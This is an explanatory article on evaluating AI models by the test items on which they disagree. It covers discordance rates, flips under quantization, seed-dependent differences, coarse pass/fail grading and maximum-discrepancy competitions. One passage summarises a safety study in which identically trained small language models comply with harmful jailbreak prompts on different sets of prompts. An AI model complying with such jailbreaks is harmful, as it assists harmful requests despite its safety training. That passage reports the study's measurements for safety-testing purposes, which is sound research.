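# Evaluating AI models on the items where they disagree

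## Items, scores and the cases on which two models differ

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what a model can do. The result is usually a single score, the share of questions the model got right, and leaderboards rank models by it. Two models can get the same score while failing on different questions. Disagreement-based evaluation is a loose family of methods for counting the questions on which models differ, finding more of them, writing them on purpose, and judging what they imply about the models.

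An *item* is one test question, prompt or task, together with the rule for grading it. The *answer key* is the set of answers that the test counts as correct. People usually write it, and it may contain mistakes. When several models take the same test, their results form a *response matrix*, a table with one row per model and one column per item, with a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. *Aggregate accuracy* is the mean of a row, which is the share of all items that the model gets right. It doesn't show which items the model got wrong. Two models that each fail 100 of 1,000 items both score 90%, even if they fail entirely different items.

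The grading rule is part of the item because changing it can change the matrix even when every answer stays the same. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) put 406 questions on Indian financial regulation to twelve language models and graded the same answers both by matching them against the text of the key and, except on yes-or-no items, by asking another language model whether they were correct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under text matching, with 75.1%, but tied for seventh under the judge model, with 92.4%. The two rankings were not positively correlated. The judge was a small model that also makes errors, so neither set of scores is definitive.

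### Two models in one table

Suppose models A and B take a test of 1,000 items. Both get the same 850 items right, only A gets another 60 right, only B gets another 40 right, and both get the remaining 50 wrong.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 850 | 60 | 910 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| **Total** | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

On a test of 1,000 items, A scores 91% and B scores 89%. The *discordant items* are the 100 that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. A gets 60 of them right and B gets 40. Their share of the test, here 10%, is the *discordance rate*. The difference between the two accuracies is the *net gap*, here (60 − 40)/1,000, or two percentage points. The 850 items that both models get right cancel in the subtraction. So do 80 of the discordant items, because B's 40 successes offset 40 of A's. A reader who sees only the two scores can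 tell that A is ahead by 20 items, but not that B did better on 40.

How far can the discordance rate move while the accuracies stay put? Take two models at 90%, each with 100 errors in 1,000. If they fail on the same 100 items, no item is discordant. If their errors never coincide, all 200 errors fall on discordant items and the rate is 20%. Every value in between that corresponds to a whole number of shared errors is possible too. In general, if the error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂ and the models fail together on a share *J* of the items, then

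discordance rate = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*J*.

The share *J* is at most the smaller error rate and at least the larger of zero and *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 1. These are the Fréchet bounds, which *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies to pairs of models that accept the same false claims. If two models that each score 90% failed independently, *J* would be 1% and the discordance rate would be 18%, close to the maximum of 20%. For A and B, the discordance rate can range from 2% to 20%. Their actual rate is 10% because they share 50 failures, about five times as many as independent errors would produce.

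Real leaderboards contain pairs from both ends of such ranges. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the raw counts for several pairs of openly available models. The three pairs below come from Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about what a sentence refers to, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects.

| Test and number of items | Models | Accuracy | Only first right | Only second right | Discordance rate |
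|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, 1,267 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2; Llama-3-8B | 77.19%; 77.11% | 121 | 120 | 19.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, 12,032 | CalmeRys-78B-Orpo; calme-2.4-rys-78b | 70.12%; 70.02% | 32 | 20 | 0.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, 12,032 | Arcee-Blitz; Homer-Qwen2.5-72B | 61.53%; 61.45% | 1,449 | 1,439 | 24.0% |

All three net gaps are about a tenth of a point, and McNemar's test, a significance test that uses only the two discordant counts, shows no reliable difference in any of them. The second pair, whose names suggest a common ancestor, have nearly the same results item by item, while the third pair differ on almost a quarter of the items. Someone comparing only the scores of Arcee-Blitz and Homer would have no reason to prefer either, but the choice would change the results on 2,888 questions.

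Other names for the discordance rate include *churn* and *flip rate*. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses *churn* when comparing language models before and after compression, which shrinks a model so that it takes fewer resources to run. Across 1,707 such comparisons, the median churn was 12.0% of items and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, a ratio of about 5.4.

### Four things that look like disagreement

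Discordance depends on which answers are right, so observing it requires an answer key. *Answer disagreement* means only that two models give different answers to an item, whether or not either is right. On a question with exactly one correct answer, every discordant item is also an answer disagreement, but some answer disagreements are not discordant, because two models can give different wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer, using two large leaderboards. On HELM, run at Stanford, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with four options. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most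 questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. If A and B behaved like the average HELM pair, they would give different answers on 20 of the 50 items they both got wrong. Together with the 100 discordant items, that would make 120 answer disagreements.

Two different answers can also both be right. In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) searched a large set of photographs for those on which two image classifiers gave the most dissimilar labels. Some of the photographs contained two objects, such as guacamole and a mortar, and each classifier named one. Such a case counts as discordant only if the answer key omits one of the objects. A key that lists only guacamole, for example, marks the correct label "mortar" as wrong.

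Disagreement among human annotators is a separate matter, since it concerns the answer key and would exist even if no model took the test. In Pall's benchmark, a second person answered 180 of the items without seeing the reference answers and matched them on 86.1%. Pall checked all eight mismatches on numerical items and found that the two people had reached equivalent results but written them differently, with a currency symbol missing or the working included. The overall mismatch rate of about one in seven therefore overstates how many reference answers are doubtful, at least for the numerical items. Where annotators differ over substance, a discordant item may mean only that one model gave the same answer as the person who wrote the key.

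Then there is the disagreement of a model with itself. Language models often produce different text when someone runs them twice on the same prompt, even at settings meant to remove chance, partly because the software that serves them is not fully deterministic. The size of the effect varies enormously with the task:

- *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports reruns of four models on paraphrased school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test, with each model always taking its most probable next word. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes changed, about equally in both directions, so that accuracy barely moved.
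- In *WatchPoint* (2026), a coding model faced 980 web-development tasks twice at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness. It switched between pass and fail on 113 of them, or 11.5%.
- In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), GPT-5.1 with access to tools answered 200 questions about a chemistry simulator four times. It got 42 always right and 40 always wrong, and the other 118, or 59%, came out both ways.

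The last figure is not directly comparable with the others, because four runs have more chances to differ than two. When an item has one or three successes in four runs, three of the six pairs of runs differ on it, and when it has two successes, four pairs differ. Two runs of GPT-5.1 therefore differed on somewhere between 30% and 39% of the items on average. On tasks like those in *WatchPoint*, a discordance rate of 10%, as between A and B, would be unremarkable between two runs of the same model. The discordance rate between two models thus includes both lasting differences and run-to-run noise, which cannot be separated using a single run of each model.

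### Items that cannot rank anyone

Items that every model passes add the same amount to every score, and items that every model fails add nothing, so neither kind can put one model above another, however much of the test they make up. If *k* of *M* models answer an item correctly, the item separates *k*(*M* − *k*) pairs of models, each consisting of one that passed and one that failed. Twelve models form 66 pairs. An item that six of them pass separates 36 pairs, and an item that eleven pass separates 11.

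Pall applied this count to the 406 regulatory questions. All twelve models answered 143 items correctly and all twelve missed 5, so these 148 items, or 36.5% of the test, separated no pair. The 134 items that between four and nine models passed made up a third of the test but accounted for 68.9% of the separations. On average, an item separated 22.9% of the pairs. This is also the average discordance rate of the 66 pairs, because both averages come from the same total of separations, added up by item or by pair of models.

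The 148 items are not useless. They help to establish that the models are good at this material in absolute terms, which is what a bank deciding whether to use any of them would want to know. Their silence is also relative to these twelve models: a weaker thirteenth might fail many of the 143, and a stronger one might solve some of the 5. Nor does it follow that a tester should simply delete them, because the gap between two models looks larger on the items that remain. (Counting separated pairs is also not the same as measuring *discrimination* in item response theory, which concerns how sharply success on an item rises with a model's ability.)

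As models improve, the number of items they all pass grows, and the best scores bunch together. A test is *saturated* when its best models score too close together to be told apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined the five best scores on each of 60 text benchmarks. Its definition of saturation also requires those scores to be near the highest level anyone has observed, and it uses *stagnation* for tests whose top scores are indistinguishable but not near a ceiling. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Saturation was high or very high (0.7 or more) on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high (0.9 or more). Of the benchmarks released in the previous two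 years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on how the standard error is computed. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues compute it as though a test of *n* items had only √*n*. If the first and fifth models on a 1,000-item test score 91% and 89%, like A and B, the index is 0.93, which counts as very high. With the full 1,000 items in the formula, it would be 0.11, which counts as low. When they used the full count across their sample, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% kept their category. The index also takes the best observed score as its ceiling, so it cannot by itself distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck.

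The index uses only aggregate scores. Two models that both score 99% can be discordant on at most 2% of items, but models with similar scores further from 100% can be discordant on many more, as Arcee-Blitz and Homer are at 61%.

### Where the idea came from

The practice of comparing models on the cases where they disagree is older than language models. In *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, Box and Hill (1967) considered scientists with several candidate mechanisms for one phenomenon, each with its own mathematical model. After every experiment, the scientist calculates which conditions would best distinguish the candidates and uses those conditions for the next experiment. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) used a similar principle to train models. Several models are trained on the same examples, and the next example to be labelled is one that half of them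 classify as positive and half as negative. In the two simple problems they analysed, error fell exponentially with the number of such queries, and much more slowly with randomly chosen ones. Software engineers also began comparing programs because it is hard to know what a program should output. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) describes giving the same machine-generated program to several C compilers and inspecting only the cases where the results differ, so that people don't have to work out the right answer to millions of tests. Some of the differences were false alarms, because the C standard leaves certain choices to the compiler, so two compilers can differ and both be correct.

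## How two models with the same accuracy can behave differently

Two models with equal accuracy can get different test items right, as Arcee-Blitz and Homer do, so that their differences cancel out in the average. They can also agree on nearly every test item but differ on material the test leaves out. Comparing the two models' rows in a response matrix reveals the first kind of difference but not the second.

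### Retrained copies

The best-known early demonstration uses questions that are not in the standard test. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained model and saw the same training examples. Only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the small final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label, varied. On the standard test, 9,815 items from a collection called MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies also agreed on most individual items. On average, two copies gave the same label on 93.1% of items. All 100 were right on 6,526 items and wrong on 526.

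McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a diagnostic test of whether a model follows sentence structure or relies on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these swaps, where guessing would score 50%, the worst copy scored 0% and the best 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. The copies performed fairly consistently on five of HANS's six broad categories and differed widely only on the items where the word-overlap shortcut fails. A developer who had trained one copy and checked it only on MNLI could not have known how it would do on those items.

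*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Identically trained copies then fail in different ways, and which one a developer gets can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The more familiar problem of a misleading cue is different, because every model trained on the data should pick up the cue and fail in the same way. An example of such a cue is the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions.

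D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. Their mean accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images correlated only weakly with accuracy on the corrupted ones, so choosing the copy with the best standard score would not reliably have produced a robust one.

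Their evidence from medical examples is more mixed. Ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test (*p* = 0.007). For a classifier of skin conditions, they tested whether the variation within each of four skin types exceeded sampling noise. Only one type gave a low *p*-value, 0.03, which would not be significant after correction for four tests, and they call these results exploratory.

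Models with nearly equal performance can also disagree when the test stays the same. *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers* (Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki, 2021) reports that top classifiers less than 5% apart in performance disagreed on between 10.64% and 28.81% of validation cases, depending on the dataset.

### Flips under compression

Developers who compress a model commonly cite nearly unchanged accuracy as evidence that the smaller version can replace the original. Quantization, a widely used method, stores each of the model's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within two points of the originals, but the discordance rate, which they call *flips*, reached 13.6%, and only one 8-bit scheme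 kept it negligible. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the totals on multiple-choice tasks by 20% to 40%. When they removed layers from one model, flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed, while accuracy changed little. GPT-4 also judged models with many flips to be worse at open-ended conversation, though that test had only 80 questions of two turns each.

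*Certifying Compressed Language Models*, an audit from August 2026, used item-level results published by others to make 1,707 comparisons, each on one task. Typical discordance was about five times the typical net gap. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were exactly equal, but in 128 of those the models differed on some items. The median discordance rate across the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, on one 198-question subject from the MMLU exam, compression made 34 correct answers wrong and corrected 34 others.

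The factor of five is not a constant of compression, because it depends on the length of the test. Suppose that each changed item is equally likely to go either way. With a discordance rate *d* on *n* items, the typical (median) net gap is then

0.67 × √(*d*/*n*).

At *d* = 12%, a test of about 110 items gives a ratio of 5.4, and a test of 1,000 items gives about 16. Many of the audit's comparisons use small tests because they cover single subjects of larger exams. Undirected changes would produce a ratio of roughly five on such tests, which shows that a net gap can be a poor measure of the total amount of change.

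A controlled experiment in the audit also compared two compressed versions of a model with each other. The versions were made with GPTQ and AWQ, quantization methods that run a small sample of text, the *calibration sample*, through the model to decide how to round its weights. The experiment gave both methods the same calibration sample in each of five runs, and drew a new sample for each run. The results below are averages over the five runs for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 GSM8K problems.

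| | AWQ right | AWQ wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPTQ right** | 65.16% | 9.12% | 74.28% |
| **GPTQ wrong** | 8.54% | 17.18% | 25.72% |
| **Total** | 73.70% | 26.30% | 100% |

The net gap is 0.58 points and the discordance rate is 17.66%. The two versions gave different answers on 28.7% of the problems, so when both were wrong, their answers usually differed. If chance decided the direction of each change, the gap from a single draw would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so a gap of 0.58 gives no reason to prefer GPTQ. Showing that the two versions are equivalent would take more items.

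This combination of model and test had the highest ratio of discordance to net gap of the eight in the experiment, about 30 against a median of 12.7. But the winner changed with the calibration sample in five of the eight, including this one, where GPTQ's accuracy varied by 4.8 points across the five calibration samples and AWQ's by 3.5. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* attributes the high ratios to how close the two compressed versions are, because the changes between them cancel more completely than those between a compressed model and its original. Test length may also explain part of the high ratios, since the GSM8K runs had 1,000 items each.

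### How a small shift in probability changes an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). At the settings many benchmarks use, the software outputs the most probable token. A small shift in the probabilities leaves most outputs the same, but can change the output when the top two tokens have similar probabilities. For example, if a model gives option B 51% and option C 49%, moving two points from B to C changes the answer, while at 90% and 10% even a ten-point move would not.

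Dutta and colleagues measured how close a model's top two options are with the *top margin*, the difference in probability between them. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Wrong answers therefore change more easily, and one 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of them, against 5.0% of the right ones. This partly explains why accuracy holds steady. At these rates, a model that starts at 60% accuracy loses 3.0 points from right answers that change, while wrong answers amounting to 5.3% of the test also change. For accuracy to stay the same, 57% of those changed wrong answers would have to become right, well above the one in three expected if they moved at random among the other three options. Dutta and colleagues do find better odds than one in three, because the remaining options are not equally likely.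 The right option must often be the runner-up when the model is wrong.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, turned the idea into a quantitative rule. The study compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with their originals, giving both the same preceding text at every position so that an early difference could not snowball. Let *g* be the gap between the log-probabilities of the two leading tokens, and Δ*g* the change that compression makes to it. The choice changes when the gap shrinks by more than *g*. For small shifts,

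share of token choices that change ≈ ρ(0) × E|Δ*g*| / 2,

where ρ(0) is the density of positions at which the gap is close to zero and E|Δ*g*| is the average size of the shift at close positions. The division by two reflects the fact that about half of the shifts widen the gap.

In practice, the share of changed tokens was close to the *total variation* between the two models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, averaged over positions. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. Compression reports usually give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which grows with the square of the shift in probabilities when the shift is small. Cutting the KL divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens, so quoting it overstates the improvement for anyone who needs the same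 outputs.

A model can produce different tokens without changing its answer, and a changed answer isn't necessarily wrong. Felicio compared two methods of pruning, which deletes weights, on the model Gemma-3-4B. Both produced the same divergence and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. How much a model changed and how much worse it became are separate measurements, and which items changed may matter more than either, particularly if those items are rare.

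### Noise near the boundary or a stable difference

If changed answers come mostly from near-ties between answer options, an item on which two models disagree may reflect little more than chance. Two compressed versions could then differ on more than a sixth of all items without either having lost an ability, and a trivial rewording of the prompts might reverse many of the results.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, reject this reading for models from different developers. They found that models scoring above 60% on MMLU-Pro gave different answers on 16% to 38% of its items, and argue that this cannot be random noise because the prompts were fixed and the decoding deterministic. But a difference that repeats on every run can still be due to chance in training. The ResNet-50 copies of D'Amour and colleagues also give the same label every time, yet two copies that differed only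 in their seed disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet images.

Repeating the process that produced the models gives a baseline for the differences between them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained one recipe with new seeds and found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points that comes from having only 1,000 items. A gap between two recipes has to exceed that variation before it can be attributed to the recipes. For GPTQ and AWQ, the equivalent control is to run GPTQ with two different calibration samples and compare the results. If those two models also differ on about 17% of items, the disagreement comes from quantization in general, not the choice of method. When a language model does the grading, the grader needs a repeat run too. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), two runs of the same grader had a chance-corrected agreement of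 0.81, where 1 would be perfect.

Testing on new items can also show whether some training runs are really better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs each of the smaller and larger versions of BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's top 15% of runs on one set of items beat the average by only 0.09% on another set, so nearly all of their lead on the first set was luck. Excluding variation due to the particular test items, the estimated standard deviation between runs was 0.21% for the smaller model and 2.08% for the larger, so some of the larger model's runs really were better than others.

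Safety testing provides the clearest separation of noise from lasting differences on individual items. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that try to get a model to comply with harmful requests despite its safety training. The researchers built 150 small models from 25 mixtures of training data, with three pretraining runs per mixture and two separate safety-training runs for each pretrained model. They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 prompts. They used the agreement between odd- and even-numbered responses to estimate how much of each model's pattern of compliance across prompts was sampling noise, then corrected for that noise so that two models with identical underlying rates of compliance would correlate at 1.

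Models that shared a pretraining run correlated at 0.984 across prompts. Models from separate runs on the same data correlated at only 0.811, and changing the data lowered this only slightly further, to 0.779. The difference between runs is therefore stable, even though it arises by chance. Fixing the seed does not remove it. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, on their own hardware and software, the new models matched the original and each other only slightly better than models from different seeds match. The difference is also moderate. On the tenth of prompts that most often broke one model, a model from another run on the same data complied about 7% less often.

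A difference between models is even more informative when it follows a describable pattern. D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread in accuracy among their ResNet-50 copies with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the copies. The spread was consistent with chance on ImageNet (*p* = 0.203), but much larger than chance would give on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings (*p* = 0.002). For the 100 copies of BERT, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that grouping them by their success on the word-overlap items gives essentially the same two groups as grouping them by the region of weight space where training left them, which is hard to explain by chance.

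A consistent difference in which items two models get right may not reflect a difference in ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. In one comparison, the two models' totals differed by only 14 correct answers. The paper estimates how much of each model's score comes from doing better on items with particular correct answers. For instance, a model that tends to answer "yes" will do better on items where "yes" is correct and worse on the others, regardless of what it understands.

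How much such patterns matter depends on how people use the answers. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study in which an AI system reads 10,000 patient records and marks those that mention a side effect. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of their analysis. A system that was right 85.0% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gave an estimate of 0.62. Two others were right 93.6% and 93.8% of the time, but the first mostly missed side effects in treated patients and gave an estimate of 0.37, while the second mostly missed them in untreated patients and gave 1.43. In a real trial of a reading programme, the estimated benefit was 0.44 when humans scored the pupils' essays, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 across eight language models.

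### Differences that pass/fail grading discards

Equal scores can hide a difference even when no disagreements cancel out. A pass/fail grade records whether a piece of work met a standard, but not by how much it passed or failed. Two models can therefore have identical rows in the response matrix, with a discordance rate of zero, and still produce work of very different quality.

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, tested this on benchmarks for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line problems, measure a quantity such as running time, check it against a threshold and then discard the number. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of these tasks with tests that also printed the number, using four models and three attempts per task. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro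 passed the same number of runs. On one task, which all three passed on every run, the median speedup was 10.9 times for Opus's solutions and 1.3 times for the others'. On another, the models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60.

With three attempts per task, the evidence is strongest for individual tasks. Across all 13 tasks, only one of the tied pairs, Opus and Gemini, differed on the finer measurements, and that difference disappeared when the analysis included only passing runs.

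A larger body of results comes from ALE-Bench, 40 programming contests that score the quality of a solution. Its official scores divide the ten best models into three tiers, where a tier is a group that a statistical test cannot tell apart. Dong and colleagues regraded the same runs as pass or fail against the median human contestant. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 contests and all ten fell into one tier, although 47.8% of all the runs on the benchmark had beaten that human. Raising the bar to the contest winner split the newest models again but gave 89% of the earlier ones a score of zero. Their alternative is a graded score. For a quantity *J* such as a speedup, with a baseline value *J*₀ and a reference value *J*₁, a valid solution earns

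log(*J*/*J*₀) / log(*J*₁/*J*₀),

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 3. Matching the reference earns 1, and there is room above it. This restored the three tiers.

Coarse grading explains less on other tasks and benchmarks. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such task in samples from three other agent benchmarks. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail grading already separated the leaders, and the graded score made them harder to tell apart. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers everyday digital work, pass rate and average score ranked systems similarly (rank correlation 0.90), though one system came eighth by pass rate and seventeenth by average score.

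Detail lost above the pass threshold can't explain the GPTQ and AWQ results either, because each version solved problems that the other got wrong. The ten leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, also differed in which tasks they solved. Each solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks, and together they solved 91%. Running a single agent ten times would also produce some of that extra coverage. A threshold can even create discordant items when two nearly identical results fall on opposite sides of it.

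When two models both get an item right, their solutions may still differ in ways a grader can use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has a judge compare pairs of correct solutions to items that the three strongest reference models all solved at the first attempt. These comparisons still helped predict the models' abilities. They helped less as the definition of a solved item became stricter, possibly because the stricter definition removed the items on which strong and weak models' correct solutions were easiest to tell apart.

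## Choosing test items by how much models disagree

Items on which models agree cannot separate them, so a tester with a limited budget can rank candidate items by how much the models' answers differ and use only the top-ranked ones. Some researchers do this to find differences between models that an existing test's score doesn't show, including differences on material the test leaves out. Others do it to predict that score at a small fraction of the cost of running the full test.

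### The maximum discrepancy competition

Running an image classifier on one more photograph costs very little, but someone has to look at the photograph to find out whether the classifier was right. The maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition, which Wang and colleagues developed for comparing classifiers, exploits that difference in cost. It has five steps:

1. Collect a large pool of unlabelled items.
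2. Run every model on the whole pool.
3. For each pair of models, measure the distance between their answers to each item.
4. For each pair, take the *k* items with the largest distances and ask people to judge the two answers.
5. Combine the pairwise results into one ranking.

With *m* models, people judge at most *k* × *m*(*m* − 1)/2 items, however large the pool is. Wang and colleagues compared 11 classifiers trained on ImageNet on a pool of 168,000 photographs from Flickr. With *k* = 30, people had to label 1,650 photographs for the 55 pairs of classifiers, about 1% of the pool. Adding a twelfth classifier would require labels for 330 more, and the earlier labels would remain usable.

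The distance should reflect how serious a disagreement is, because confusing two breeds of dog is a smaller error than calling a dog a watermelon. Wang and colleagues measured the distance on WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The distance between two labels is the sum of the weights of the links on the shortest path between them, and the weights halve with each level down. A drake and an American coot, both water birds, are 0.0037 apart, compared with 0.0859 for a fountain and a church.

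The photographs went through two filters before the labelling. A photograph qualified only if both classifiers gave their labels a probability of at least 0.8, which excludes near-ties like those that cause many of the changed answers in compressed language models. A set could also include at most three photographs that the same classifier had given the same label, so that a single repeated mistake would not fill the set.

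Five graduate students then answered two yes-or-no questions about each photograph: whether it contained the object the first classifier named, and whether it contained the object the second named. They did not have to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

| Outcome | Share of the 1,650 photographs | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one classifier right | 53.5% | Counts for one and against the other |
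| Both right | 32.9% | No winner; the photograph usually contains two objects |
| Neither right | 13.6% | No winner, but a weakness of each; the correct label stays unknown |

For the ranking, let *a*ᵢⱼ be the share of the photographs chosen for classifiers *i* and *j* that *i* labels correctly, and let *b*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢⱼ/*a*ⱼᵢ. If *i* is right on 20 of the 30 and *j* on 10, then *b*ᵢⱼ is 2. The final scores *r* satisfy

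*r*ᵢ ∝ Σⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ *r*ⱼ,

so a good result against a strong opponent counts for more than the same result against a weak one.

### Two classifiers that ImageNet could not separate

VGG16BN and ResNet34 score 73.36% and 73.31% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a net difference of 25 images. In the MAD competition, VGG16BN came ninth and ResNet34 came last. ResNet101, which scores 77.37% on ImageNet, ranked between them. Wang and colleagues suggest that networks like VGG may perform better on hard photographs than networks that use a similar amount of computation but have residual connections, shortcuts that carry a signal past some layers.

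One competition is weak evidence for a claim about network designs. Each classifier's rank depends on 300 photographs, 30 for each of its ten opponents. The competition also tested only one trained copy of each design, although copies that differ only in their random seed can disagree on many images. Wang and colleagues checked whether the ranking was stable with fewer photographs, and with more than 15 per pair its rank correlation with the final ranking exceeded 0.90. But those smaller sets came from the same 1,650 photographs, so the check cannot show whether a new pool would produce a similar ranking. Selecting only the most extreme disagreements also introduces bias.

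The competition ranked the 11 classifiers in mostly the same order as ImageNet. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89, although the ranks they print give 0.87. PNASNet-5-Large moved furthest, from third on ImageNet to seventh in the competition.

The photographs may be more useful than the ranking, because they reveal patterns that accuracy figures don't and that a developer could act on. Some classifiers named an object with high confidence because of its usual surroundings, such as "toaster" for a picture of toasted bread or "snorkel" for an underwater scene. Of the two best classifiers, one tended to name objects in the foreground and the other objects in the background.

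Wang and colleagues describe MAD as a complement to ordinary accuracy, partly because it gives no absolute measure of performance. If a classifier is right on 60% of its photographs, that doesn't show how often it errs in general, because the photographs were chosen from those on which another classifier disagreed with it. The method also assumes that the competitors are reasonably good, since the mistakes of poor classifiers may reveal little. When two classifiers make the same mistake, the distance for that photograph is zero, so no annotator sees it.

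### From human vision to reward models

The idea comes from research on human perception, where Wang and Simoncelli introduced it in 2008 as "maximum differentiation", a way to compare models that predict a perceived quantity such as image quality. As *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* explains, the method generates two stimuli that differ as much as possible according to one model while the other model's response stays fixed. The models then swap roles. If a person sees an obvious difference between two images that a model rates as equal, the model has made an error. According to *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models*, researchers usually choose between vision models by fitting them to thousands of individual measurements, whereas this method needs only a single visual experiment.

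*Controversial stimuli* (2019) applies the same principle to neural networks that serve as models of human recognition. A program synthesises images on which two networks disagree, rather than searching a pool for them, and it needs no correct labels. When people classify such an image, their response cannot match both networks, so it counts against at least one of them.

That guarantee distinguishes controversial images from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Any controversial image fools at least one of the two networks, but an adversarial example made for one may fool the other in the same way and so fail to separate them. Photographs collected because classifiers get them wrong have the same weakness. In one such set of 7,500, Wang and colleagues found that VGG16BN and ResNet34 gave the same wrong label to 3,149. However, the guarantee holds only when a question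 has one right answer. In the MAD competition, both classifiers were right about almost a third of the photographs, even though their labels differed.

Cognitive scientists have used this approach to choose experimental conditions. *Toward 'Computational-Rationality' Approaches to Arbitrating Models of Cognition* considers four models of how people judge their confidence in what they perceive. The researchers simulated all four and ran the experiment only in the conditions where the predictions diverged most. The results separated two models that had seemed to explain the behaviour equally well.

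Disagreement is harder to measure in text, because two good answers to the same request can have few words in common. In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran eight language models from around 2023 on 30,000 instructions in each of four areas: scientific knowledge, mathematics, writing and coding. They converted each response into a vector representing its meaning and chose the instructions on which two models' responses were least similar. They also penalised instructions that resembled ones already chosen. Without that penalty, four of the ten writing instructions for one set were about poetry. Thirteen postgraduates compared 280 pairs of responses in each area and could declare a tie.

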